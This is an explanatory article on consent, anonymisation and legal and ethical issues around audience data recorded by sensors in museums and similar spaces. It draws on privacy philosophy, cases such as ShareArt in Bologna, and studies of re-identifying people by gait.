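# Consent, anonymisation and data handling for audience behaviour recorded by sensor-equipped AI environments

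## What a sensor-equipped space records about its audience

Museums, shops, stations and interactive artworks increasingly contain sensors that record the people inside them. These may be cameras over the door, depth sensors in the ceiling, microphones in an exhibit or radio receivers that pick up passing phones. Software, often using machine learning, turns the signals into positions, gestures, viewing times or guesses about age and mood. The audience here means everyone within range of the sensors, including people who are only passing through. A behavioural log is the stored, time-stamped record of what those people did.

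Yoshimura, Krebs and Ratti (2016), in *An analysis of visitors' length of stay through noninvasive Bluetooth monitoring*, note that museums traditionally studied their visitors through observation and surveys, which cover only limited stretches of space and time. Sensors can record all day without requiring visitors to fill in a form. blooloop's *Museums embracing AI without policies to guide its use, UNESCO-ICOM survey finds* (2026) reports that a survey of more than 400 museums in 90 countries found them adopting AI without the policies and training it needs. The survey covered AI in museums generally, not sensors in particular. Shops have a commercial motive. Spider's Web's *Akceptuję kamery w sklepach. Ale to już przegięcie* (2026), published on 3 December, describes AI analysis of shoppers' behaviour at Westfield centres in Poland as a way to earn more, and Trojánek (2026), in *Kamer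 analyzujících obličeje v Česku přibývá*, reports that the Czech tobacconist chain Traficon began scanning faces this summer to target advertisements.

### An imagined gallery and its numbers

The example from here on is an imagined installation in one dark room of a gallery, where projections and sound change as people move and talk. The floor has 12 zones. A depth camera tracks each visitor's body as a skeleton of 32 joints, 30 times a second. An ordinary camera beside the main screen faces the visitors, and microphones pick up what they say. The room is open eight hours a day and receives 600 visitors a day, who stay 20 minutes each. It therefore holds about 25 people at a time, or about two per zone.

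A 20-minute visit recorded at 30 frames a second produces 36,000 frames. Each frame stores a visitor's skeleton as 32 joints with three coordinates each (across, up and away from the camera). That is 96 numbers per frame, or 3,456,000 per visit, and 600 visits a day produce about 2 billion. A single microphone sampling 16,000 times a second adds another 460 million readings over an eight-hour day. These totals exclude data from the face camera.

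The 2 billion is an upper estimate, since people block each other from view and the software loses track of joints. At four bytes per number, a day of skeletons takes up roughly 8 gigabytes, and 300 opening days would fit on one ordinary hard drive, so storage costs will not force anybody to delete the log.

Real installations already record data at this scale. *Thresholds*, a virtual reality artwork by Mat Collishaw, let visitors walk for six minutes through a recreation of an 1839 photography exhibition. *Data-Driven Visiting Experiences* (Benford, Darzentas and colleagues, 2022) describes 5,271 complete logs of visitors' head and hand positions from the artwork, recorded 90 times a second. A full six minutes gives 32,400 readings, close to the imagined gallery's 36,000 frames, but each reading covers three points on the body instead of 32.

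### From the sensor to the stored log

A sensor first produces a raw signal, which is its output before any analysis. The signal's contents depend on the physics of the device.

| Sensor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Video camera | The light and colour that reach each pixel, typically 25 or 30 times a second |
| Depth camera | The distance from the sensor to each point in view, which gives the shape of a body |
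| Thermal camera | The infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off, so that people show up in the dark |
| Lidar | The time a laser pulse takes to return from a surface, which builds up a cloud of points in space |
| Radar | The radio waves that a body reflects, which give its distance and speed and, at close range, movements as small as breathing |
| Microphone | Changes in air pressure: speech, laughter, footsteps |
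| Wi-Fi receiver | The signals that phones send out, or the way bodies disturb radio waves crossing a room |

Museums have also used Bluetooth for at least a decade. Yoshimura and colleagues used it to measure how long people stayed in the Louvre. *Measurement and analysis of visitors' trajectories in crowded museums* (Centorrino, Corbetta and colleagues, 2019) reconstructed visitors' paths through the Galleria Borghese in Rome to help manage the building and preserve the art. *Managing Crowded Museums* (2020) describes the choice among such technologies as a trade-off between accuracy, invasiveness and difficulty of installation. The sensors differ a good deal in how well they identify a person, but the steps that follow are much the same.

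Suppose a woman walks into the imagined gallery at 14:05. The depth camera's raw signal contains only distances. In the detection step, a neural network trained on many labelled examples classifies one region of the image as a human body. Another model then estimates where her 32 joints are. Detection can miss a child behind an adult or mistake a coat stand for a person.

Detection alone would leave 36,000 unconnected sightings of the visitor. Tracking software links them by predicting where each body will be a thirtieth of a second later, matching new sightings to those predictions and keeping the same number for each match. She might become visitor 417. If she passes close behind someone, their numbers may swap, and if she steps out to take a call, she may come back as 431. But while the track lasts, the system holds a history of one particular person, even if nobody knows her name.

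Tracking also captures people the operator has no interest in. ShareArt, a project in Bologna's municipal art collections, aimed to measure attention to artworks. According to the project's technical document, cited in EDRi's *No place for emotion recognition technologies in Italian museums* (2021), written by the digital rights group Hermes Center, the software gave every visitor in the camera's view a numeric ID and followed them whether or not they were looking at the work. This is hard to avoid, because a system cannot detect who stops in front of a painting without first tracking the people who walk up to it.

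The software computes derived data from the track. For visitor 417, this might include her path, her speed, the seconds she spent in each zone and the moments when she raised an arm. The face camera could add an estimated age, and speech recognition could add her words. Worm, Marchal and Castagnos (2025), in *BIRD*, reduced each of 51 visits to the Nancy Museum of Fine Arts to five numbers: duration, average speed, path length, stops made and works seen. A clustering algorithm, which groups records with similar numbers, then sorted the visits into four groups. The researchers matched these to an older typology of museum-goers as ants, fish, butterflies and grasshoppers. An ant follows the walls and sees nearly everything, while a fish glides through the middle of the room. They present the study, with its 51 visitors, as a proof of concept, but they needed only a path and a list of works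 to assign each visitor a type.

Then comes the stored log, and here the operator has a real choice. The same day in the imagined gallery, seen by the same depth camera, can leave behind any of these:

| What the gallery keeps | Numbers per day |
|---|---|
| Every depth image, at 640 × 576 points | about 320 billion |
| Every skeleton | about 2 billion |
| Each visitor's zone, once a second | 720,000 |
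| Visitors per zone per hour | 96 |

The last row is the same size as one visitor's skeleton in a single frame. An operator who keeps only that row could truthfully call the room a people counter. Keeping the second row gives the operator a detailed movement record of 600 people, though the sign at the door might be the same in both cases.

It also matters where the software discards the raw data. With on-device processing, the analysis happens inside or beside the sensor, and only derived data leave it. V-Count's *People Counting for Art Galleries*, a manufacturer's product page, describes a sensor that processes depth data itself, stores no identifiable images and sends out only anonymous counts. If the vendor's claim about its own product is accurate, the raw signal exists for much less time, but the sensor still has to detect each body before counting it.

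The final step is later use, which often nobody planned in detail when the sensors were installed. A virtual reality headset has to track the wearer's head to make the picture move correctly. Benford and colleagues later used the logs from *Thresholds* to draw heat maps, which showed that visitors stood at the sides of the display cases instead of the ends, avoided the busy corridors and tended to pause at the windows, where a riot was going on outside. They also found that 41% of visitors had picked up a photograph at least once. Designers can use these findings, which came from data that the artwork needed for another reason.

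In *The Measurable Self*, the artist aycademirli describes an installation that detects the participant, draws live graphs from their hands and posture, builds a heat map of their movements and surrounds them with floating numbers. The installation ends with the words "Subject Categorized".

### What operators want from the data

A sensor-equipped space may react to people in the moment, measure its audience, or build a dataset for research or for training models. These three uses have very different logging requirements.

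Reacting to visitors requires the least storage. When a visitor in the imagined gallery raises a hand and the wall brightens, the software needs only the current frame and perhaps the last second or two. The Art Newspaper reports that Glenstone, a private museum in Maryland, uses video analytics from the company BriefCam to automatically alert staff when someone gets too close to a work or strays from the outdoor trails. These alerts do not depend on older footage.

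A space needs more data to react to its visitors if it also has to predict what they will do. In *Adaptive museum system*, Forghani, Gepshtein and colleagues at Loughborough University aim for exhibits and surroundings that rearrange themselves in real time. Their design treats each component of the museum as an autonomous agent that responds to a forecast of where visitors will go and an analysis of what they can see from there. These are research aims, and by their account no museum yet works this way. But a forecast has to be checked against how real people moved, and the obvious source is a log of earlier visitors. *Managing Crowded Museums* raises the related question of whether a system could classify visitors by how they begin their visit, in which case the room would be reacting to a profile as well as to a gesture.

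Most museums seem to want to measure their audience, though their ambitions vary widely. The Hugh Lane Gallery in Dublin charges no admission, so it cannot count visitors from ticket sales. According to Smart Dublin's *Dublin's Hugh Lane Gallery*, the gallery and the city council worked with the technology company Arm on a system of connected cameras that would process images on the camera, store no footage and send anonymised numbers to a dashboard. Managers would see heat maps of movement, lengths of stay and some demographic information about the audience. They hoped to use these to plan exhibitions, test signs and save on lighting and heating. Smart Dublin describes the project as on hold during the Covid-19 restrictions and not yet operational, so it is evidence of what a careful operator wanted but not of how the system performed.

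ShareArt went further and was put into use. ENEA, Italy's national agency for new technologies, energy and sustainable economic development, built it with Bologna's museums authority, and Smithsonian Magazine reported that the partners installed 14 small cameras. ENEA's *Cultural heritage* (2021) explains that a camera near an artwork detected faces turned towards it and recorded how many people there were, how they approached, how long and from what distance they looked, and their gender, age group and mood. L'Indipendente's *Uso illegittimo di IA e dati* (2023) adds that the design allowed the data to be broken down by group, to show, for example, which routes men preferred or where children liked to look from.

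The trial produced limited results. ENEA's first reported findings were that most visitors came alone and wore their masks correctly. It covered ten works during the pandemic, when the rooms were nearly empty, and ENEA later told L'Indipendente that it had ended the tests without reaching its goals. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, reprimanded both institutions in April 2023 without fining them, and the project stopped.

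London institutions that say they are only measuring their audiences differ in how much they record. Outernet, an open-sided entertainment building at a busy junction, reported almost 6.3 million visitors in a year, more than the British Museum. The Art Newspaper found that Outernet gets its figures from BriefCam's analysis of surveillance video, tracks gender and is exploring how long people linger and why. Tate uses cameras only to count visitors, and asks them directly when it wants to know more. The National Portrait Gallery has good reason to want accurate counts, because a faulty system once missed more than 600,000 visitors in 12 months, but it told the paper that it has no plans to use its current supplier's sensors to read "sentiment" from faces. A museum can therefore have equipment capable of far more than it is used for, and starting to use those capabilities would take a change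 of policy and possibly of one software setting.

Visitor-counting products often do more than count. V-Count, which supplies the Royal Academy of Arts, told The Art Newspaper that its sensors determine gender and age without capturing images. Even if no image is kept, software that reports how many women came in has to assign a sex to each person who passes.

Building a dataset is the most demanding use because it requires detailed, lasting records of individuals. In the Nancy study, for example, Worm and colleagues approached visitors at the start of their visit in February and March 2019, explained the purpose and asked them to sign a consent form. The 51 who took part wore eye-tracking glasses and wandered freely for 57 minutes on average. They also answered 23 questions beforehand and 29 afterwards, on topics including age, education, motives, fatigue and tolerance of crowds. The team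 published the paths and answers for other researchers to use in recommendation systems, crowd simulation and path prediction, and it plans to add gaze data. blooloop's *Dalí Museum uses eye-tracking technology to explore art appreciation* (2026) describes a similar university project at the Dalí Museum in Florida, which records where participants look and for how long.

Participants in Nancy knew that they were in a study, but nobody discussed participation with people in the streets of Trento, in northern Italy. *Verso una città smart e dispotica?* (Caso, 2024) describes how two EU-funded research projects there collected personal information in public places with surveillance cameras and microphones. The Garante declared the processing unlawful in January 2024, and Biometric Update's *Italian data regulator not standing for privacy violations by city or company* reports a fine of €50,000.

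The equipment does not limit the data to one of these uses. The imagined gallery needs skeleton data to react to visitors. If it saves that data, it can use it to measure its audience next month, and the year after it can give records of 180,000 visits to a company that trains movement models. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for the Analysis of User Experience*, a study at the Palazzo Braschi museum in Rome, starts with motion sensors and suggestions for improving the layout, then goes on to discuss new forms of visitor profiling and applications "in public and private contexts".

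### The basic legal terms

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Fondazione Carisbo's *Informativa privacy videosorveglianza* (2024), the camera notice of a Bologna foundation with museum rooms, paraphrases this more narrowly as information capable of identifying someone, directly or indirectly. The record "Stood in zone 7 for 94 seconds" identifies nobody by itself, but it is personal data if it relates to a visitor whom someone could identify. Italy's culture ministry follows the wider definition in its video surveillance notice (MiC, 2026), which lists people's movements and physical presence as personal data alongside their images. The list also covers employees and suppliers, who are easily overlooked as part of the audience but spend far longer in the room than visitors.

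The law applies to every step of data processing that involves an identifiable person, but operators tend to judge a system's privacy by its final output. For example, Garante Privacy (2025) opens its decision on traffic-counting cameras in Milan with a claim that the system was privacy-proof because the document it produced showed no faces or number plates.

The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and it is responsible for that use. Sometimes the controller is easy to identify, as when the National Museum of Ireland's *Privacy Policy* names the museum itself. In Milan the controller was a mobility agency that the city owns outright. In the imagined gallery it could be the gallery, the artist or both. A technology supplier that only follows the gallery's instructions is a processor, which has lighter duties, but it becomes a controller in its own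 right if it starts using the recordings to improve its own product. Partners who decide together are joint controllers and need an arrangement that divides their duties. ENEA and the city of Bologna had no such arrangement, which L'Indipendente lists among the Garante's objections to ShareArt.

A legal basis is the ground that makes a use of personal data lawful. The GDPR recognises six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interests, which a controller may invoke when it has a real need that people's rights do not outweigh. The Italian ministry relies on the public-interest task for its cameras. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests when they carry out their tasks, so a municipal museum and a private gallery with identical sensors may need different legal bases. According to ENEA's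 spokesperson, the Garante also considered that the agency had no suitable legal basis for ShareArt without a specific research project on the subject.

Four laws come up repeatedly:

- The GDPR, in force since 2018, governs nearly every use of personal data in the European Union.
- The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their purpose and risk, and prohibits some uses outright.
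- Canada's PIPEDA, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, covers private organisations' commercial activities and generally requires people's knowledge and consent.
- Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private entities to obtain a written release before they collect identifiers such as face geometry or voiceprints, and it allows individuals to sue.

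The two European laws apply side by side. In *Regolare il futuro*, a speech to the Italian parliament as president of the Garante, Stanzione (2024) argued that data protection law would still govern the core of AI after the AI Act, namely the use of personal data for automated decisions and training. A gallery could therefore install a system that the AI Act permits and still have no legal basis for the log it keeps.

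## Whether people in a public place have privacy to lose

People who defend recording in public places often rely on a short argument:

1. What people show in public is not private.
2. Sensors in a public place record only what people show there.
3. So recording takes no privacy away.

One argument holds that people in a public place have no privacy to lose. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, calls a version of it the "knock-down" argument because it has persuaded so many philosophers, judges and companies. In her example, the argument goes that someone who wears a red sweater downtown has shown it to everybody and cannot expect passers-by to look away, forget it or never mention it, because that would restrict their freedom to look and talk.

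Nissenbaum finds the same reasoning in *Florida v. Riley* (1989), a court case in which a police officer in a helicopter at 400 feet had seen what he took for marijuana plants. Justice O'Connor agreed that this was not an illegal search, and compared it to looking at private property from the road, where nobody expects police to shield their eyes. Companies have used the same argument. In 1990 the software firm Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a CD-ROM with profiles of about 120 million Americans, and defended it by saying that the information came from the public domain. They cancelled it after an estimated 30,000 letters of protest, but never accepted that it violated anyone's privacy.

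### Norms for information in public

People in public still object to some questions about themselves, which suggests that they keep some privacy there. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of asking a stranger in Times Square for their name. The question is out of place, even though a name is hardly intimate and the square is very public.

Nissenbaum explains such reactions with the idea of contextual integrity, which she introduced in 1998 and developed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Every social setting has norms about personal information. Norms of appropriateness determine what people may ask or reveal there, and norms of distribution determine who may pass it on to whom. A patient tells a doctor about symptoms but not about salary, and the doctor may discuss the symptoms with a colleague but not with the patient's employer. Information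 flows properly when it follows both kinds of norm. On this account, people can lose privacy even in a public place, where what they do is not secret.

In a later version, Nissenbaum (2007), in *Privacy in Context*, describes a flow of information by the person it is about, its sender, its recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle", meaning the conditions on which it passes. The imagined gallery shows how much can change even when the visitor does exactly the same thing:

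| | Another visitor sees her | The gallery logs her |
|---|---|---|
| Person concerned | Visitor 417 | Visitor 417 |
| Sender | Visitor 417, by moving about the room | Visitor 417, by way of a depth camera |
| Recipient | The people in the room | The gallery, perhaps the artist, the technology supplier and later buyers |
| Type of information | A glimpse of someone raising an arm | The position of 32 joints, 30 times a second |
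| Conditions | She can see who is there, and they soon forget | She cannot tell who will look, and the record lasts until someone deletes it |

A supermarket customer accepts that other shoppers will see into her trolley. Nissenbaum points out that the customer has not agreed to let the shop record what is in it, sell the data and model her behaviour. The knock-down argument equates consent to being seen with consent to all of this. Nissenbaum compares the distinction to copyright, which lets an author publish a work without giving up control of it.

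If these norms are only habits, there may be little reason to respect them. People got used to aeroplanes overhead, and they may get used to depth cameras. Nissenbaum accepts that at least some of the norms must protect something of independent value. Drawing on the philosophers James Rachels and Ferdinand Schoeman, she answers that people need to be able to show different sides of themselves to different people. Schoeman describes someone who is active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco but does not discuss her sexuality with her family and colleagues in Sacramento. Marching in a public street does not mean she has agreed to be confronted about it at work.

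Nissenbaum concedes that her approach is somewhat conservative, since it treats departures from past practice as suspect. She regards a broken norm as a reason to investigate, and accepts that the new practice may be better. Diamantis explains in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) that the analyst first finds an established setting that resembles the new one and checks whether information flows in the same way. If it does not, the analyst asks whether the change serves general moral and political values or the purposes of the setting. Diamantis fears that in court this would favour companies, which can pay for better arguments about which setting is comparable and what its purposes are. Other critics he cites argue that two conscientious analysts could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

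Museums at least have an established practice for comparison. According to Murphy and Villaespesa, in *Innovation, data and social responsibility*, visitors could see the older surveys and interviews taking place, and researchers sought their informed consent, except perhaps when counting people at the door. By that standard, hourly counts continue an old practice, but collecting skeleton logs without asking does not. A gallery's lawyer could still argue that the data serves the gallery's purpose by improving exhibitions, and contextual integrity does not settle how much weight that argument deserves. But the critics' doubts concern where to draw the line, and do not support the claim that nothing shown in public is private.

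### What a human onlooker lacks

The claim that sensors record only what people show assumes that a sensor is just another onlooker. Nissenbaum quotes a detective novel in which a murder suspect says he was jogging in Central Park. Hundreds of people saw him, but nobody noticed him, so he has no alibi. Most people rely on this kind of anonymity whenever they go out.

A gallery attendant might remember for a week that a woman in a green coat laughed at the projections, but the log can keep a record of her laugh for years. A computer can also search the log in a few seconds for everyone who stood in zone 7 for more than a minute last March, which the attendant could not do from memory. *Invisible Walls and All-Seeing Eyes* adds that recordings let unseen observers elsewhere watch interactions that would once have vanished as soon as they ended.

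Onlookers also rarely share what they see with one another. Nissenbaum imagines a man whom one person sees in chinos and a blue polo shirt, and another sees buying three cases of wine. A third overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a fourth sees him on a march for gay and lesbian rights. None of them learns much, but someone with all four observations would know a good deal about him and could infer more. Nissenbaum also quotes the computer scientist Larry Hunter, who in 1985 asked what would happen if he and all his neighbours wrote down everything they saw from their windows and pooled their notes. They would have a detailed profile of everyone who walked past.

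Sensors can also measure things people cannot see. The imagined gallery is so dark that visitors can barely see each other, but a depth camera with its own infrared light can still track their wrists and knees. It is hard to argue that people "show" these movements to anyone, let alone the breathing that radar detects.

If the gallery keeps only the number of visitors per zone per hour, its records contain far less about each visitor than the attendant saw. The defence that visitors were already visible is therefore fairly good for a people counter that discards everything else, but poor for a skeleton log.

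### Mrs Aremac at her window

The philosopher Jesper Ryberg defended cameras in 2007 with a thought experiment about Mrs Aremac, an old lady who can no longer walk well enough to take part in public life. In the passage that Guelke quotes, someone helps her each morning to an armchair in her third-floor bay window, where she watches the street until evening. She surely does nothing wrong, and Ryberg asks why a camera on the third floor should be any different.

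Lever (2007), in *Mrs. Aremac and the Camera*, sets out Ryberg's replies to the obvious objections. Ryberg argues that a person's eyes can zoom in on people and follow them just as a camera can. People in the street may be as unaware of Mrs Aremac, the onlooker in his example, as they are of a camera. A policeman on patrol may suspect them of crime, as a camera operator may, yet few people think that he violates their rights. Ryberg concludes that street cameras used against crime do not violate a right to privacy. He does not deny that people have some interest in privacy in public, or that cameras could be wrong for other reasons.

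Benjamin Goold, a legal scholar, replied in 2008 that state surveillance differs in kind from being watched by a lonely neighbour like Ryberg's Mrs Aremac. He also thought Ryberg had picked the most harmless observer possible. If a man who got sexual pleasure from spying on his neighbours watched them instead, they might well feel that he had invaded their privacy, even if he saw exactly what she saw. Goold argued mainly about observation alone, but he added that much of the threat in practice comes from storing and sharing the pictures. His remarks on shopping malls apply more closely to a gallery. A private company can ban people from its premises, refuse to serve them or pass on its recordings, so being watched by one may be more like being watched by the state than by Mrs Aremac.

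Lever's reply is partly about power. Mrs Aremac's watching has no effect on what other people can do, whereas police cameras exist to affect it, and a government needs a justification that she does not. Authorisation matters even when the observer sees the same thing. Lever mentions an American woman who sued because her doctor had brought an assistant to her home birth without asking. She also argues that Mrs Aremac's attention comes and goes, while a running camera keeps recording. Lever compares the camera to a prying neighbour who spends less time at the window but notes down more.

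The point about power applies only partly to a gallery, because a gallery does not arrest people, although a city museum is a public authority. The point about attention applies in full, though philosophers still disagree about it. *Why Extending Actions through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy* argues against Persson and Savulescu, who hold that if a single look does not violate the right to privacy, a prolonged one cannot either. But the imagined gallery also records what it sees. Few people would find Ryberg's Mrs Aremac so obviously innocent if she, too, wrote down the posture of every passer-by 30 times a second and kept the notes in an archive that other people could buy.

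Lever thinks cameras can violate privacy, depending on whether they are necessary to prevent comparably serious harm and whether their operators could reduce the threat to privacy without losing the benefit.

### Six ways recording can harm an audience

"Loss of privacy" covers several different harms, and a measure that prevents one may do nothing about another.

| Harm | What happens | Example in the imagined gallery |
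|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Someone sees or hears what a person meant to keep from them | Staff replay a couple's whispered quarrel |
| Sensitive inference | Someone works out a private fact from data that looked harmless | A tremor in the wrist joints suggests an illness |
| Unequal treatment | The operator or its software treats people differently because of what the sensors detected or missed | The walls ignore a wheelchair user whose body the software fails to detect |
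| Inhibited behaviour | People hold back because they know or suspect that they are on record | A visitor who would have danced stands still |
| Leak | The data reach someone the operator never meant to have them | A former partner finds out from a stolen log that a visitor comes every Thursday |
| Gradual extension | The operator adds new uses one at a time | Skeletons saved to fix a tracking fault end up in a report for a sponsor |

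Camera footage can expose people without being hacked or sold. Schneier's *Who Watches the Watchers?* reproduces a news report about two camera operators at Sefton Council in Merseyside who were jailed for turning one of the council's street cameras on a woman's flat. They filmed her for several hours, including while she was undressing and in the bath, and the pictures appeared on a large screen in the council's control room.

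Inferences about sensitive traits can do harm even when they are wrong. If software classifies a limp as drunkenness, the visitor may have to deal with a security guard. Software meant to infer moods from faces carries the same risk, and scientists dispute whether it can do so.

The harm from a leak depends on whether someone can link a track to a person, which movement and voice data sometimes allow. Even records that seem dull can put people in danger. Nissenbaum recalls that the man who murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer had traced her through driver records, which the authorities had collected for licensing and nobody had thought of as secret.

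Gradual extension is the hardest to notice because no single step seems worth a protest. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) distinguishes "chops", which are large and obvious intrusions, from "nicks", which are small and barely disturb existing norms, and argues that unchecked nicks condition a society to being watched. Nicks are also a problem for contextual integrity. If each one shifts what people expect, an analyst who compares the newest sensor with last year's practice will find very little change, so the comparison should be with practice before the first sensor.

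### Do people behave differently when someone records them?

The worry that being recorded inhibits people has a long history in law. Germany's Constitutional Court, quoted in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), reasoned that a person who is unsure whether someone is permanently storing a record of deviant behaviour "will try not to attract attention by such behaviour". This is a plausible psychological claim that researchers can test.

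The broadest evidence comes from *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, a systematic review and meta-analysis. It found that about 48% of participants were aware of the camera and 15% changed their behaviour. The results depended heavily on how researchers measured the change. Only two publications reported both awareness and change. In the one that used subjective reports, 80% of the people who noticed the camera changed their behaviour, compared with 9.8% in the one that used objective measures. All of these people were research participants, so they are an imperfect guide to a gallery audience.

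The most useful single study, *Video Surveillance Captures Student Hand Hygiene Behavior*, compared how often pupils in Kenyan primary schools cleaned their hands after using the toilet with and without a video camera running. With only an observer nearby, they did so after 54% of 3,929 toilet visits. With both an observer and a camera, they did so after 60% of 1,581 visits, a rate 1.11 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.20). The whole effect came from schools that had received soap, where the ratio was 1.28. In schools with hand sanitiser, where more than 80% of pupils already cleaned their hands, the camera made no difference. Some children stared or gestured at the cameras.

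An observer was present in both conditions, so the study measures the effect of adding a camera to a human onlooker. That effect was small, whereas the argument from visibility implies there should be none. A human observer can have a much larger effect. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians cleaned their hands 3.75 times an hour when observed and 1.48 times when not.

People know they ought to wash their hands, however, and the court was concerned with people who stop doing unusual things. Some research comes closer to the court's concern. *Eye tracker as an implied social presence* reports that people who know a device is tracking their gaze look in more socially approved ways, so a gallery that studies attention with eye-tracking glasses may be recording polite behaviour rather than where visitors would normally look. In an experiment with a representative sample,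 Festic, Buchi and colleagues found that digital monitoring caused people to censor themselves, but this was online. By contrast, the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, an evidence summary for police in England and Wales, cites a review in which cameras did not appear to change how much people used an area.

This is thin evidence for a claim that debates about privacy rely on so heavily. *Big brother*, a 2024 study of surveillance and perception, also notes how little research there is on the psychological effects of surveillance. None of these studies measured whether people dance, talk or linger less in a room that records them. It seems reasonable to expect a modest effect on average, and perhaps a larger one on people who have more reason to fear attention. Operators also have a reason to find out, because if people change their behaviour when sensors are present,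 the logs are a poor guide to how they behave otherwise.

### What recording is good for

Safety is the best-supported benefit of public cameras. Alexandrie (2017), in *Surveillance cameras and crime*, reviewed seven randomised and natural experiments, which isolate the cameras' effect better than before-and-after comparisons do. Crime fell by 24 to 28% in public streets and urban subway stations, but cameras did not reduce it in car parks or suburban stations. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on the villain*, studied Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. Cities with more crime might buy more cameras, which would distort a direct comparison, so the researchers relied on differences in camera numbers linked to the earlier presence of local camera manufacturers. Denser networks led to steeper falls in crime, especially crime visible in public.

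The University of Oxford's *Surveillance cameras boost locals’ sense of safety* describes research combining more than 22,000 Chinese procurement records with household surveys. Higher spending on cameras made local residents feel safer, but migrants felt safer only if they had strong social ties in the neighbourhood.

Murphy and Villaespesa write that the National Gallery in London uses machine learning to predict attendance at temporary exhibitions, hoping to raise income and improve visits. Museums also need data to show their funders that people come and take an interest. Visitors gain if a gallery uses its records to find a bottleneck or a label that nobody reads.

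Sensors can also make a space accessible. A visitor who cannot hold a controller could steer the imagined installation by tilting her head, and the system could lower an image for someone in a wheelchair. Recorded paths through the room might show that wheelchair users never reach zone 11. Some artworks cannot exist without sensing their audience. A room that did not respond to her would fail a visitor who came to play with light and sound, and she may enjoy being noticed.

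The answer to Lever's question about less threatening means differs for each of these. The artwork has to sense people but can delete the data on each movement almost at once, and so can the image that adjusts its height. Security staff may need to keep video long enough for someone to report a theft. The gallery can find a crowded corner from hourly counts. But to discover that wheelchair users turn back before zone 11, it needs individual paths and a way to identify who uses a wheelchair, so helping those visitors would require collecting data about their disability.

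## Identifying people from how they move and speak

A log without names can still identify a person. In the imagined gallery, the software singles out visitor 417 as soon as it tracks her, because it can then treat her differently from everyone else in the room, for example by dimming the wall whenever she comes near. It recognises her if she returns a week later and it matches her with her earlier record. It names her only if something connects that record with her name, such as an online ticket scanned at 14:05.

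Recognising people can harm them even when their names are unknown. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025), in *BFId*, compare this kind of recognition to noticing the same stranger on the bus to work every day. They imagine an oppressive state that uses a coffee shop's Wi-Fi to record people on their way to a protest. Its militia could wait near the shop until the same people walked past again, without knowing who they were. A name is also easy to add later, since one visit with a named ticket would identify the person in every earlier visit that the software can match with it.

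### From a recording to a match

Recognition software first isolates the person from the surroundings. With a depth camera, this can be as simple as subtracting an image of the empty room from every frame, which leaves the person's silhouette. A skeleton tracker keeps joint positions instead, and a voice system keeps a few seconds of speech.

A neural network then turns the sample into a biometric template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on recordings of many people until two samples from the same person produce similar lists and samples from different people do not. Ideally, the template is unaffected by things that change from day to day, such as the person's coat or the microphone.

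Finally, the software compares the new template with stored ones. It often uses cosine similarity, which treats templates as arrows and scores each pair by the angle between them. If both arrows have length 1, the software multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. For example, if last week's template for visitor 417 was (0.8, 0.6, 0), a new template of (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96, and one of (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0 + 0.36 + 0 = 0.36. With a threshold of 0.7, the software would accept the first as a match and reject the second.

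Raising the threshold for a match lets fewer strangers through but rejects the right person more often. Researchers therefore often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where strangers are accepted as often as the right person is rejected. Guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

Some systems use a classifier with one output for each known person instead of a template. The classifier always selects one of these people, so it misidentifies anyone else the sensor records.

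### Eight sensors and 199 walkers

*MultiGait* (Todt, Dissert and colleagues, 2026), from a laboratory in Karlsruhe, is the most useful comparison of sensors. It recorded 199 people with eight types of sensor at once, from four viewpoints. One set of sensors faced the walking path at hip height, and the others pointed down from about 2.2 metres, as a ceiling camera would. Each session consisted of 120 short walks, in which participants walked normally, walked as if late for a meeting, carried a backpack, carried a crate of bottles or went through a turnstile.

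The first session took place in November 2024, and the team invited everyone back in February and March 2025. Of the 199 people, 36 attended two sessions and 28 attended all three.

The researchers then tested published recognition systems in two ways. Within a session, the software learned from most of a person's walks and had to identify the rest. Across sessions, it had to identify walks from the second session after learning only from the others. These are the results for the best combination of software and viewpoint:

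| Sensor | Within one session | Across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 100% | 78% |
| Depth camera | 100% | 77% |
| Video camera | 100% | 73% |
| Thermal camera | 100% | 72% |
| Near-infrared camera | 100% | 54% |
| Radar | 83% | 9% |
| Wi-Fi, from changes in the received signal | 99.6% | 2% |
| Wi-Fi, from feedback that devices send to the router | 99.3% | 1% |

Radar's 83% comes from a single viewpoint, and radar did much worse from the others. A random guess among 199 people is right 0.5% of the time, so the Wi-Fi results across sessions are close to chance. Radar did a little better but was still wrong ten times out of eleven.

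Todt and colleagues show that replacing video with depth cameras, lidar or radar does not always protect privacy, although vendors and researchers often recommend it for that purpose. From the hip-height viewpoint, the best system using depth images recognised 77% of walks across sessions, compared with 59% for video. This is probably because the gait software reduces every image to a silhouette, and depth cameras produce cleaner ones. Video still records the face, which the gait software ignored.

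The results suggest that a break in tracking does not protect a visitor's anonymity within a single visit. If visitor 417 steps out to take a call and is renumbered 431 when she returns, she is still wearing the same clothes and shoes, so software of this kind could probably link the two halves of her visit. Recognition is harder in a gallery than in the laboratory, though, where participants walked alone, avoided loose clothing and heels, and gave the software dozens of walks to learn from. Gallery visitors stand about, lean on each other and block the camera's view.

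Repeat visits are much harder to link. A depth camera that identifies the right person three times out of four is too unreliable to control access to a building, but it might be good enough for a marketing department to estimate how many people come back. That accuracy was measured on at most 64 people, because the other 135 never returned.

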